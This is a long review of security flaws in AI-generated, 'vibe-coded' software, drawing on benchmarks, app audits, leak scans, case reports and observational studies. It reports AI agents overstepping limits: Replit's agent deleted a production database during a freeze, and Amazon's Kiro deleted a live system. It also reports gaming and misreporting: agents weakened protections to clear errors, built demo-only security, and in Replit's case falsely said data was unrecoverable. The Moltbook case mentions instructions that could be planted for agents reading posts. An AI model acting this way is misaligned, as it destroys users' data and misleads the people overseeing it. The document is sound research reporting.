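Karpathy's account of verifiability suggests that training mostly rewards code for working. If so, the share of programs that work should rise faster than the share that are also secure. The earlier models in Claude Code fit this prediction well. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the functional score rose by 33 points and the secure score by less than five. The share of working solutions that were vulnerable hardly changed.

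Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in Google's models. In the OpenHands harness, Gemini 3 Pro passed the functional tests on 50.5% of the tasks, up from 19.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its secure score was only 10.8%, up from 8.1%. They conclude that current training methods can make code work much more often without improving its security enough.

Since then, the pattern has reversed. From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.1, the functional score rose by nine points and the secure score by almost 27. The functional score had less room to rise, but that does not explain why the secure score more than tripled. AI companies may have started to reward secure code in training, in which case the improvement would be expected under this account. Models may also have become better at programming in general, including security. The scores are consistent with both explanations. The gap remains large, but its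 narrowing shows that it is not a fixed feature of models trained this way.

On this account, agents should also do worst on rules specific to one application, such as who may see which order. DryRun's results are consistent with this, since the most widespread problem was missing access control. All three agents had this problem in both apps, mostly because anyone could use sensitive functions without logging in. But Zhao and colleagues found that models had different weak spots. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was comparatively good at access control, while Kimi K2 did better at cryptography. The same problems do not seem to be hardest for every model, so this part of the account still needs a proper test.

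There is better support for the idea that models should be good at finding flaws because a successful attack is easy to verify in training. Anthropic also offers the model behind Fable 5.2 as Claude Mythos 5.2, with fewer restrictions on security work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark. The same underlying model wrote working and secure code for only 36.9% of the leaderboard's tasks. The two figures come from different tasks, and a request to hunt for flaws already indicates that there is something to find. Some of the vulnerabilities may also have been in the model's training data, as some of the leaderboard's fixes evidently were.

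## Audits of vibe-coded software in use

Laboratory tests use tasks that researchers chose and programs that no customer relied on. To find out how secure vibe-coded software is in practice, researchers have to find programs that people built this way and put online. These are hard to identify because hardly anyone labels a program as vibe-coded, and the finished code doesn't show whether anyone read it.

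### Finding vibe-coded applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched GitHub, a website that hosts code repositories, for traces of two tools. Claude Code leaves a settings folder called ".claude" in a project. Lovable, a website that turns a written description into a working app, is listed as the author in the app's web page. The search found 74,800 repositories, of which 38,078 remained after the researchers removed tutorials, poorly documented projects, and very small or very large ones.

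Deng and colleagues then checked who had written the code. Programmers save changes to a repository in batches called commits, and many AI tools sign the commits they make. An application counted as vibe-coded if an AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines. The researchers found a fair amount of human-written logic in applications below that threshold. In total, 9,041 applications qualified.

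An app whose maker reviewed every line would also meet these conditions, because they only cover who wrote the code. Deng and colleagues think careful review is unlikely because the apps were built so fast. The median app has 8,254 lines, and the median time from first commit to last is 8.4 days. At about 1,000 lines a day, a proper review would probably take a professional several hours daily.

About 96% of the applications were web apps, and 984 of those had working URLs. The researchers audited a random sample of 200 of these 984.

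### From 11,150 reports to 1,186 vulnerabilities

In the first part of the audit, two AI agents, Claude Code (with an Anthropic model) and GitHub Copilot (with an OpenAI model), each examined every app twice, using different security instructions each time. They produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. Deng and colleagues merged the duplicates and kept only flaws that an AI had introduced, which left 2,125 candidates.

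Another agent then checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw, and tried to demonstrate the flaw with a harmless request to the live site. This cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently examined the code and website for each remaining flaw. They counted a vulnerability only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it, which left 1,186.

So 44% of the candidates failed checking, even after the researchers removed duplicates. Unchecked reports from AI auditors can greatly exaggerate the number of flaws, but the auditors seem to have missed few real ones. Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the apps without seeing the earlier results and found nothing new, though a sample of 20 can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 15%. The system also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a test application.

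Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. Allowing for sampling error, the share among all 984 apps is probably between 86% and 94%. The median vulnerable app had six vulnerabilities. Deng and colleagues rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities as critical or high severity and about 9% as low.

Three categories made up 60.2% of the vulnerabilities:

- Broken access control, found in 64% of the apps, lets people see or do things reserved for others. The online shop that shows a customer a stranger's order has this flaw.
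- Injection, found in 54%, happens when a program treats text from outside as a command.
- Authentication failures, found in 51.5%, are faults in how an app establishes who somebody is.

Short programs also had vulnerabilities. Apps with up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.1 and those with more than 20,000 lines averaged 12.4, but the smaller apps had almost four times as many per thousand lines.

### Eight ways the flaws arose

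For each vulnerability, two of the researchers read the code, its history and any comments, and independently described how the flaw arose. They grouped the causes into eight failure modes. Knowledge defects account for 63.4% of the vulnerabilities, objective defects for 23.1% and memory defects for 13.5%.

| Class | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | The agent adds a protection in one place but not everywhere it belongs | 9.3% |
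| Memory | Forgotten obligations | The agent postpones a security task and never returns to it | 4.2% |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | The agent builds something that only looks secure enough for a demonstration | 14.7% |
| Objective | Function-fix side effects | The agent weakens a protection to get rid of an error | 8.4% |
| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | The instructions ask for something unsafe, and the agent complies | 0.8% |
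| Knowledge | Hallucination | The code relies on a technical feature that does not exist | 1.1% |
| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | The code breaks a security rule that nobody stated | 55.5% |
| Knowledge | User-dependent security | The agent leaves a security step to a user who may not know about it | 6.1% |

A login page illustrates a forgotten obligation. The code looks up the account that belongs to an email address and then logs the visitor in. In shortened form:

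```
const user = await storage.getUserByEmail(email)
// TODO: Add password verification here ...
// For now, just log them in.
req.login({ userId: user.id }, ...)
```

The lines that begin with two slashes are comments, which the computer ignores. The database had no place for passwords yet, so the agent left a comment about adding a password check later. It never added the check, and the app went online. Anyone who knew a customer's email address could log in as that customer with any password.

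An owner who tested the page with the right password would have seen it work. Trying a wrong password or reading the comment would have exposed the problem, even to someone who can't program. Deng and colleagues rated 90% of the forgotten obligations as critical or high.

Incomplete change propagation is harder to spot. In another app, the agent added a check for an API key, a secret code that a program has to send with each request. Two lines show the result:

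```
app.use('/api/v1', validateApiKey, v1Router)
app.post('/whisper-transcribe', handler)
```

The first line sends every request for the new part of the app through the check, `validateApiKey`. The second line, from an older part, lacks the check. The agent had left 11 older functions like this, so strangers could still use them without a key. A vibe coder who asked for the check and tried it on the new part would have seen it work.

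Karpathy's habit of pasting in error messages until they go away can lead an agent to fix a feature in a way that makes the app less secure. In one app, logging in produced an error from the database service, so the agent added a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. This got rid of the error, but anyone who found the username and password could get in.

Other agents produced protections that did nothing. One "encrypted" users' access codes with a standard encoding that anybody can reverse, and noted that this was for a demo. Another called an encryption function that does not exist, which would normally stop a program, but this one caught the error and continued without effective encryption. In a third project, the agent followed written instructions to hide a secret key with a Caesar cipher, a method from Roman times that shifts each character.

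### Rules that nobody stated

More than half of the vulnerabilities (658) violated a security rule that the request didn't mention. Typical rules are to scramble passwords before storing them, to check permissions on the server where users can't tamper with the check, and to disable any commands in text from outside before showing it on a page. A vibe coder who has never heard of a rule won't know to ask for it, and the app usually works the same without it.

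The result fits Karpathy's account of verifiability, in which training rewards visible functions more than unstated requirements. However, Deng and colleagues worked mainly from the repositories, which do not normally preserve the conversation between user and agent. If an agent skipped a check to get a demo working and left no comment, the flaw would look like the result of an unstated rule. They acknowledge that they could recognize insecure instructions only where some trace remained. The 55.5% figure is therefore less certain than the number of vulnerabilities, although agents often repeated such mistakes in their replay experiment.

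### No human-written apps for comparison

The audit can't show that AI made these apps less secure than they would otherwise have been. To show that, researchers would have to run the same audit on human-written web apps of similar size and purpose that were built just as quickly. The audit's results also can't be used to compare AI-written and human-written lines in the same apps, because Deng and colleagues kept only the flaws that an AI had introduced.

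Deng and colleagues list figures from OWASP, which publishes a well-known ranking of web security risks. OWASP found broken access control in 3.74% of applications, compared with 64% in the audit. Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers directly, because OWASP covered different kinds of applications and used different methods. The audit ran four AI audits per app, followed by manual checks, which might find far more flaws than ordinary testing.

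The sample is also limited to web apps with public code that carry traces of Claude Code or Lovable. Companies' private apps could be better or worse. Apps made with the two tools had similar problems, which is some evidence that the results don't depend on one tool. Claude Code was also one of the auditors, so it may have missed the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, but Copilot and the human checks somewhat reduce that risk.

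The missing comparison with human-written code matters less to a customer deciding whether to give such an app a passport number, because the app is unsafe whether or not a human would have written a safer one.

### Known vulnerabilities with an AI's signature

The Vibe Security Radar, a tracker from Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab), starts with vulnerabilities already reported in several public databases, including the CVE catalogue. According to SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, software finds the commit that fixed a vulnerability, traces the faulty lines back to the commit that introduced them, and checks that commit for signatures of 40 AI coding tools. A language model then assesses whether that commit caused the flaw.

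The count stood at 74 vulnerabilities in March 2026. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* dates about 18 of these to the second half of 2025 and 56 to the first three months of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six in January, 15 in February and 35 in March. The latest count on Georgia Tech SSLab's dashboard, *Vibe Security Radar*, is 78, including 43 rated critical or high, but it only covers up to 24 March.

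The true number is almost certainly higher, since the tracker can recognize an AI's work only if the commit is signed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that suggestions accepted inside a code editor leave no signature, and neither do AI-written changes that a programmer commits. Programmers may also erase signatures when they merge several commits into one. The lab also found a published fix for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned, and it can't trace a flaw without one.

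Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, estimates in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the real number is five to ten times higher. He bases this on projects such as OpenClaw, a popular AI agent with more than 300 security advisories. OpenClaw appears to be heavily vibe-coded, but the lab could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of those advisories. OpenClaw alone is a weak basis for a multiplier, since other projects may preserve more AI signatures or use less AI.

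OpenClaw accounts for five of the ten most recent vulnerabilities shown on the dashboard, so part of the rise in early 2026 may reflect scrutiny of a single program.

Relying on signatures also distorts comparisons between tools. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, which Zhao attributes partly to their leaving the clearest signatures. A tool that leaves no signature would have no cases attributed to it, even if its code had caused some.

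The count also can't be converted to a rate, because nobody knows how much code the tools wrote. If programmers committed three times as much AI-written code in March as in January, we might expect three times as many vulnerabilities even if the quality of the code hadn't declined. The 78 cases make up about 0.2% of the 46,831 advisories. Zhao points out that the lab found no sign of AI in the other 99.8%, which doesn't mean that people caused them all.

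A signature also doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the code, so a careful reviewer may have missed some of the 78. Despite its name, the tracker covers AI-written code in general, mostly in software that people share and maintain. Even a very insecure booking site built by a hobbyist is unlikely to get a CVE.

### Scans for exposed data

Other researchers have looked for apps that expose private data to any visitor. In May 2026, RedAccess, an Israeli cybersecurity company, searched for apps made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* reports that this was easy because these companies host customers' apps on their own web domains, which let RedAccess find thousands of them through Google and Bing.

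About 5,000 of the apps were open to anyone who had the address, and close to 2,000 of those seemed to reveal private data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) instead reports 380,000 publicly accessible "assets", about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. The two accounts differ on whether 2,000 or 5,000 apps exposed something sensitive, and neither gives a failure rate for vibe-coded apps. RedAccess found the apps while investigating unauthorized AI use for its customers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

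Journalists checked some of the examples, and Axios confirmed that outsiders could read a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and a British cabinet supplier's conversations with its customers. Replit replied that people can choose to make an app public, and that public apps are supposed to be accessible. Base44 said that two of the apps had been made public deliberately, and complained that RedAccess had withheld the addresses it needed to investigate.

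RedAccess also said that some tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. Such an app could expose a company's records even if its code had no flaws, so reviewing the code might not reveal the problem.

The German security company Crissy Field published a scan in November that includes the total number of apps examined. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that the company found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public archive of web pages and examined the 34,545 that store data with a service called Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in, and 7,403 sent records containing email addresses.

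The larger figure, 71% of the projects examined, greatly overstates the danger because some sites have to send data to people who haven't logged in, as a restaurant's website does with its menu. The 21% that sent email addresses are a better sign of trouble, although some of those addresses may be public contact details.

Some of the leaks were serious. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* mentions a database with more than 1,000 passport records. The leaks apparently came from missing or misconfigured database access rules, a weakness already recorded in a 2025 CVE for Lovable apps. Lovable says the problem affects Supabase users more widely. It is impossible to tell how much Lovable contributes without a similar scan of Supabase apps built without it.

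### AI-written and human-written code in the same projects

Large open-source projects let researchers compare AI-written code with human-written code, which the audits don't do, because agents and people contribute to the same software. Many of these projects review contributions before accepting them, so the results apply mainly to AI-assisted programming rather than to vibe coding. Researchers typically track each accepted line until someone changes or deletes it, and try to work out why.

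In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) compared AI-written and human-written code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Overall, AI-written lines needed changing about as often as human-written ones. But they needed corrective changes, such as bug fixes, at a 46% higher rate, and AI agents' contributions also introduced more security weaknesses.

In projects that accepted more changes without review, AI-written code needed more upkeep relative to human-written code. This ratio rose by about 6% on average for every additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed changes. At that rate, it would be about a third higher in a project that left 70% of its changes unreviewed than in one that left 20% unreviewed. Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of not reading the code, but it is only a correlation. Projects that skip review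 may have other weaknesses, such as poor tests.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 projects until the end of 2025 and found no sign that AI-written code needs replacing sooner than human-written code. At any given time, lines from agents were 17% less likely to be modified than lines from people in the same project. Most of the difference came from agents that developers supervise, mainly Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Code from Devin, which works more independently, did not differ significantly from human code in how likely it was to be modified. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the changes to agents' code and 32.5% of the changes to people's code.

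The 17% difference depends on counting every pull request equally. Rahman and colleagues illustrate this with an invented project that accepts 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, and nobody touches them again. The share of code that changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does. When they counted every line equally in their real data, the difference between agents and people was no longer statistically significant.

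*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the same code in 88 ways. Code from supervised agents tended to last longer than human code in nearly every analysis, though the size of the difference varied. For Devin, the result depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was modified sooner when each line was treated as separate evidence. Only three did after accounting for how lines in the same project often change together, and randomly shuffling the labels produced about as many such findings.

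Rahman and colleagues also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data. They too found no significant overall difference, but whether AI-written code needed more corrections depended on how they classified the purpose of each change. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgements, while language models agreed with them about as well as two people agree with each other. Xia and Miller used rules backed up by a language model, and their classifications matched a researcher's very closely on a sample of 100 commits. Their finding therefore deserves some weight, but it needs to be confirmed on other projects.

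How long code lasts is an imperfect measure of its quality. The login page that never checks a password would count as long-lived if nobody noticed the flaw. The human group probably also contains AI-written code without a signature, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Several other studies found little or no difference in defects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes to the changes that caused the bugs. People's pull requests were slightly more likely than agents' to contain such changes, but the difference was mostly not significant. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined pull requests at one company. Programmers more often submitted a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change, but they also submitted more new features, so they may have been busier. Allowing for this reduced the difference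 to 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that the last change to a file before a human bug fix came from an AI less often than expected by chance. This is weaker evidence, because the last change to a file may not have caused the bug.

Other results are less favourable to AI. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits involving AI were smaller than matched human ones but needed more follow-up changes. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 218 projects by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, which found that agents' pull requests had 62% higher odds of needing a confirmed fix within 30 days. Together, these studies do not establish a general difference in either direction, because they cover different agents,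 projects and periods and count different things as defects.

A single type of warning can dominate the defect totals from automatic quality checks. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), these checks found 429,247 defects in human-written Python code, 185,110 in code from an OpenAI model and 574,916 in code from Qwen. But 202,259 of the human defects came from one warning, about code that reaches into the internal parts of another component. Without that warning, the human total falls to about 227,000, much closer to the OpenAI model's.

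## Case reports of failures

Audits count flaws that somebody could exploit, while case reports trace a single failure from the mistake to the people it affected. They show that a type of failure does happen and how its harm spreads, but not how often it happens. Lovable alone reported more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, according to Deng and colleagues, and very few of them reach the news. Those that do are a biased sample, because an AI agent deleting a database makes headlines, while an employee making the same mistake might not.

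Like the audit of 200 vibe-coded apps, case reports can't show whether people would have written safer software. Explanations of the failures may also be biased, because a company that sells coding tools has a reason to blame a user or an employee, and its competitors have a reason to blame the tool.

### Lovable's open databases

Lovable's users also have a model write the code that connects their app to its database, which is usually hosted by Supabase. On many websites, the visitor's browser requests information from the site's own server, which selects the records to fetch. In a typical Lovable app, the browser queries the database directly. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) compares going through a server to delivering people's mail, and querying the database directly to letting them into the post office to collect it.

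The browser needs a key to use the database, and anyone can find that key in the page's code. Supabase intends this, so the database itself has to decide who may see what. It does so through row-level security, a set of rules that decide which user may read or change which record (a row in a table). For the online shop, the rule for reading orders could look like this:

```
alter table orders enable row level security;
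create policy "own orders" on orders
  for select using (auth.uid() = customer_id);
```

The first line turns on the protection. The other two let a visitor read an order only if the visitor's user ID matches the customer ID stored with it. Without any such rule, a stranger with the public key can read every order. The owner would see no difference when trying out the shop, because its pages request only the orders of whoever is logged in. To find the problem, someone has to send the database a request that the pages never make.

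*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, found a flaw in Linkable in March 2025. Linkable is a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. Palmer edited one of the page's requests to fetch the whole table of users, and received about 500 email addresses. He and a colleague then wrote a script that tried the same thing on 1,645 apps from Lovable's showcase. It found inadequate access rules in 170 of them (10.3%). The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services. The script examined only homepages and never logged in, so it could have missed other vulnerable apps. Showcased apps are also not a random sample of Lovable apps.

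Strangers could sometimes write to the database as well. In May, Palmer found that Linkable's rules now seemed to work for logged-in users, but he could bypass them by removing the login details from his request. He then added a record for himself marked "paid", though he had not paid.

Palmer writes that Lovable at first denied a problem. In April it introduced a security scan, which checked whether an app had any row-level security but not whether the rules were right. An app with a rule that let everybody read everything would have passed. The same month, Albergotti reports, Lovable told users that sites built with it were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", but recommended a human security review for sensitive data. The official record, NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), marks the vulnerability as disputed, because Lovable argues that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting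 their app's data. Futurism's *Vibe Coded Apps Are Spilling Users' Personal Information* reports that a year later Lovable again told WIRED that configuration was ultimately the creator's responsibility.

Palmer's employer had an interest in the result, but the flaw is beyond reasonable doubt. An engineer at another company independently extracted home addresses and personal debts from Lovable apps, and the November 2026 scan that Cybernews covered found the same missing rules. It is harder to say how much unread code contributed, because nobody asked the 170 owners whether they had read theirs, although Lovable's customers include many people who couldn't have read it. The direct connection to the database was also a risky design. Alex Stamos, SentinelOne's security chief, told Albergotti that the odds of doing it correctly were extremely low.

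TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* describes an education app whose access check was reversed, so it blocked logged-in users and admitted visitors who weren't logged in. The app exposed more than 18,000 users' records. Taimur Khan, who found the error, thought a human reviewer would probably have caught it.

### Moltbook's missing rules

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and comment. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, left all the programming to AI, writing on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" and only had a vision for the technical architecture. Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, and its database lacked row-level security.

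In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found Moltbook's public key within minutes of opening the site. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the key let them read 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations and about 1.5 million access tokens, each of which would let a thief post as one of the agents.

The damage could have spread well beyond Moltbook. Some private messages contained keys to OpenAI accounts, which a thief could have used at the owners' expense. The researchers could also edit any post, so an attacker could have planted instructions for the thousands of agents that read the posts. Wiz did not report that anyone had done either.

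Moltbook's team responded quickly, but the repair took four rounds and just under three hours. The first fix came 83 minutes after Wiz reported the problem and protected the table with the tokens. The second protected the private messages. Wiz then discovered that it could still change posts, and after the third fix Wiz found more tables that anybody could read. Someone who had only repeated Wiz's original request after the first fix would have seen it blocked and might have thought the work was finished.

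The team thanked Wiz for the report. Schlicht did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper.

Moltbook is the clearest example of vibe coding among these incidents, because its founder used the term himself. Wiz researcher Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that the app had been made with "zero human touch". The founder could have reviewed code he didn't write, but a reviewer who knew about row-level security would have had good reason to check for it. Wiz sells security services, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same fault.

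### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent 12 days trying out Replit's coding agent. He let it write an app and run commands on the app's database. Programmers normally keep the production database, which holds the real data, separate from a development database that they can safely experiment on. Replit did not yet separate the two automatically. Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was supposed to change nothing, but no technical barrier prevented it from making changes.

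Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the production database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent said this was impossible, but he then restored it himself.

The agent also wrote an apology saying it had "panicked" and ignored its instructions. Many reports repeated this as an explanation, but it is poor evidence of the cause, because a model can generate a plausible account of its motives whether or not the account is true. This agent had also just been wrong about something much easier to check.

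Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, and worked on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Masad also promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. The Stack considered the incident overblown, because backups existed and Lemkin had simply believed the agent. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

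Replit confirmed in a statement that its agent deleted the data. Reading the app's code would not have prevented this, because the agent did the damage by running a command it had permission to run. An employee with the same access could have made the same mistake, which is one reason companies limit what their programmers can do to live data.

### Claude Code's leaked source

Anthropic's programmers build Claude Code largely with Claude Code. *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June that Boris Cherny, who leads the tool, had not written a line of code by hand for eight months. So when the tool's source code leaked on 31 March 2026, it was natural to suspect that AI had caused the leak.

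Before releasing a program like this, developers usually convert the source into a compact file that computers can run but people find hard to read. The conversion can also produce a source map, a debugging file that links the compact code to the original source and may contain a complete copy of that source. Developers who want to keep their source private must leave the map out of the published package. Inspecting the files in the finished package would have caught the mistake. Functional tests would not have, because the application code had no errors and the program ran normally.

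*VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) reports that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code shipped with a 59.8-megabyte source map containing about 512,000 lines of source code. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed the file and posted about it on X. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), people copied the code to several public repositories within hours, so withdrawing the package could no longer undo the leak. The leak did not include the weights of Anthropic's models, but competitors could now study the harness.

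Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that Anthropic blamed "human error" in packaging and said no customer data or credentials had leaked. Cherny wrote that a manual step in the release should have been better automated, according to ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*. NineTwoThree's *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering* quotes his explanation that the team had not done one of the steps correctly. His remedy was more automation, with Claude checking the results.

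Xie nevertheless presents the leak as a direct example of a vibe-coded product failing, arguing that a model asked to turn on source maps will do so without excluding them from the package. That could happen, but Xie offers no evidence that a model wrote these packaging rules or that nobody reviewed them. If a person missed a manual step, it makes little difference who wrote the application. Nolan reports a similar leak of Claude Code's source in February 2025, months before Cherny stopped writing code by hand. Anthropic's account isn't conclusive, because the company has a commercial interest in clearing its product, but the link to unreviewed AI code is still a guess.

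### Amazon's disputed outages

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* about the incident. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro deleted the system in order to rebuild it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Kiro had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve its actions.

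Amazon replied in February that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected only a service for viewing costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had chosen to delete the system, but it made peer review mandatory for access to production. Both accounts can be true because, as in Lemkin's case, an agent can carry out a destructive step it has chosen only if somebody has given it the power to do so.

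A larger dispute followed in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which locked customers out of the checkout for six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the *Financial Times* had seen an internal document naming "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The phrase was removed before the staff meeting about the document.

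Amazon said that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that the *Financial Times* had since corrected some of its initial claims.

These accounts conflict less than they seem. An "AI-assisted change" could include a change an engineer makes by hand after asking a model for advice. The draft also covered several months, while Amazon's denial concerned the recent incidents. The one incident Amazon describes involved overreliance, but not vibe coding. It is unproven whether unread code caused any of the earlier incidents.

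At least one public record already omits this distinction. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code. The entry's summary is AI-generated. Anyone who used such entries to count failures of AI-written code would count this one as confirmed.

### The outages of November 2026

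In mid-November 2026, Microsoft 365, which has more than 450 million users, stopped sending and receiving email. Over the next six days, outages also hit the US aviation regulator, Chase bank, United Airlines and several others. Social media users quickly blamed cyberattacks and rogue AI, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. All the affected organizations denied being hacked, and most of the failures came from system upgrades that went wrong.

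Unread AI code was another suspected cause of the Microsoft outage. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* cited the chief executive's April 2025 statement that AI was writing as much as 30% of the company's code. But that figure doesn't show which code failed, and Microsoft had not attributed the outage to AI.

According to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), Microsoft's initial report traced the failure to a bug in a July fix for the servers that stand in front of Microsoft 365. The bug made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load, and the faulty code had been in use worldwide for more than three months. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. Woodruff, a programmer who worries about unread AI code, accepts this and treats all the November failures as the work of people who wrote and reviewed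 software the old way. That goes further than Microsoft's denial, which leaves open whether a model helped write the July fix.

AI may have contributed to some of the other outages by finding security flaws. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 in its October update, compared with about 170 a year earlier, because AI tools now find them so quickly. Each fix changes the code and can break something else, and Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, links some of the outages to such patches. Microsoft's own July fix came before the October update, so that update's size can't explain it. But at other organizations, a team with eight times as many fixes to install has much less time to test each one, so a hurried patch could have caused an outage even if a person had written every line of it.

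## Surveys and interviews on who reads the code

In most of these incidents, outsiders could not tell whether anyone had read the code. To find out what people usually do, researchers have studied recordings of vibe coding, watched professionals at work and run surveys.

### Recorded vibe coding sessions

Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding: programming through conversation with artificial intelligence*, searched YouTube and Twitch for "vibe coding" in March and April 2025. They chose five of 35 videos for close analysis, totaling about 8.5 hours and covering four projects. They preferred largely unedited recordings in which someone worked on a serious project and thought aloud.

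All four programmers called their work vibe coding, but all looked at code at least some of the time. They usually jumped from point to point, which Sarkar and Drosos call "impressionistic scanning", and rarely read line by line. They sometimes judged a change by how much green (added code) and red (deleted code) the editor showed. They also looked for familiar function names and read the model's comments. One accepted a large batch of changes within two seconds. After scanning the code, they ran the app, and if it failed they either pasted the error back to the model or looked for the cause themselves.

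Scanning works because an experienced programmer knows roughly what the code should contain. It can reveal a call to the wrong service or a needlessly complicated solution, but it is less likely to reveal a missing permission check, because a diff doesn't show code the model never wrote. Many of the flaws Deng and colleagues found in vibe-coded apps were omissions of this kind.

The programmers' trust mostly depended on what they had checked. One programmer often rejected the model's suggestions and said that reviewing changes "helps me remain in control to some extent". Another, who was making an animated diagram, accepted code with little inspection and refused to fix an error by hand, citing Karpathy's post. This programmer's trust grew when a difficult animation worked, although a working animation is poor evidence of how well a jagged model will do other tasks.

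*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covers both professionals and people without professional training. It analyses seven recorded sessions (about 16 hours and 254 prompts) and 13 videos in which people gave their opinions of vibe coding. Four of the five professionals in the sessions read at least some code. The fifth, who was making a game, never did, and neither did the two non-professionals. Reading seldom led to a rejection, though. Two of the four people who read code accepted every change, as did all three who read none.

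One of the non-professionals worked on a web app for nearly five hours without opening a file. Of this person's 79 prompts, 43 contained error messages copied from the screen, including 31 in a row, sent over about an hour, that contained nothing else. The person envied senior developers, who would have recognized the term in the error. Chou and colleagues call this unwilling trust, because the user doubted the model but kept relying on it.

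Professionals had more choice about whether to read the code. One let the model write sloppy code for a page's design because the quality didn't matter there, but suspected that the model had written its tests so that they would pass. Others accepted code unread for their viewers' benefit, including one who told them "We are just full out vibe coding" before accepting everything.

The title refers to repeating a request without new information, in the hope of a better result. Such repeats made up about 40% of the prompts from the two people who relied on the model most, and typically under 20% for the others. People who had looked at the code could tell the model where the problem was.

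### Professionals at work

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience. Each worked with an agent for 45 minutes on a task of their own choice. Nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three let the agent lead and did not necessarily read its code, though they watched its decisions and tested the results. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly for explanations.

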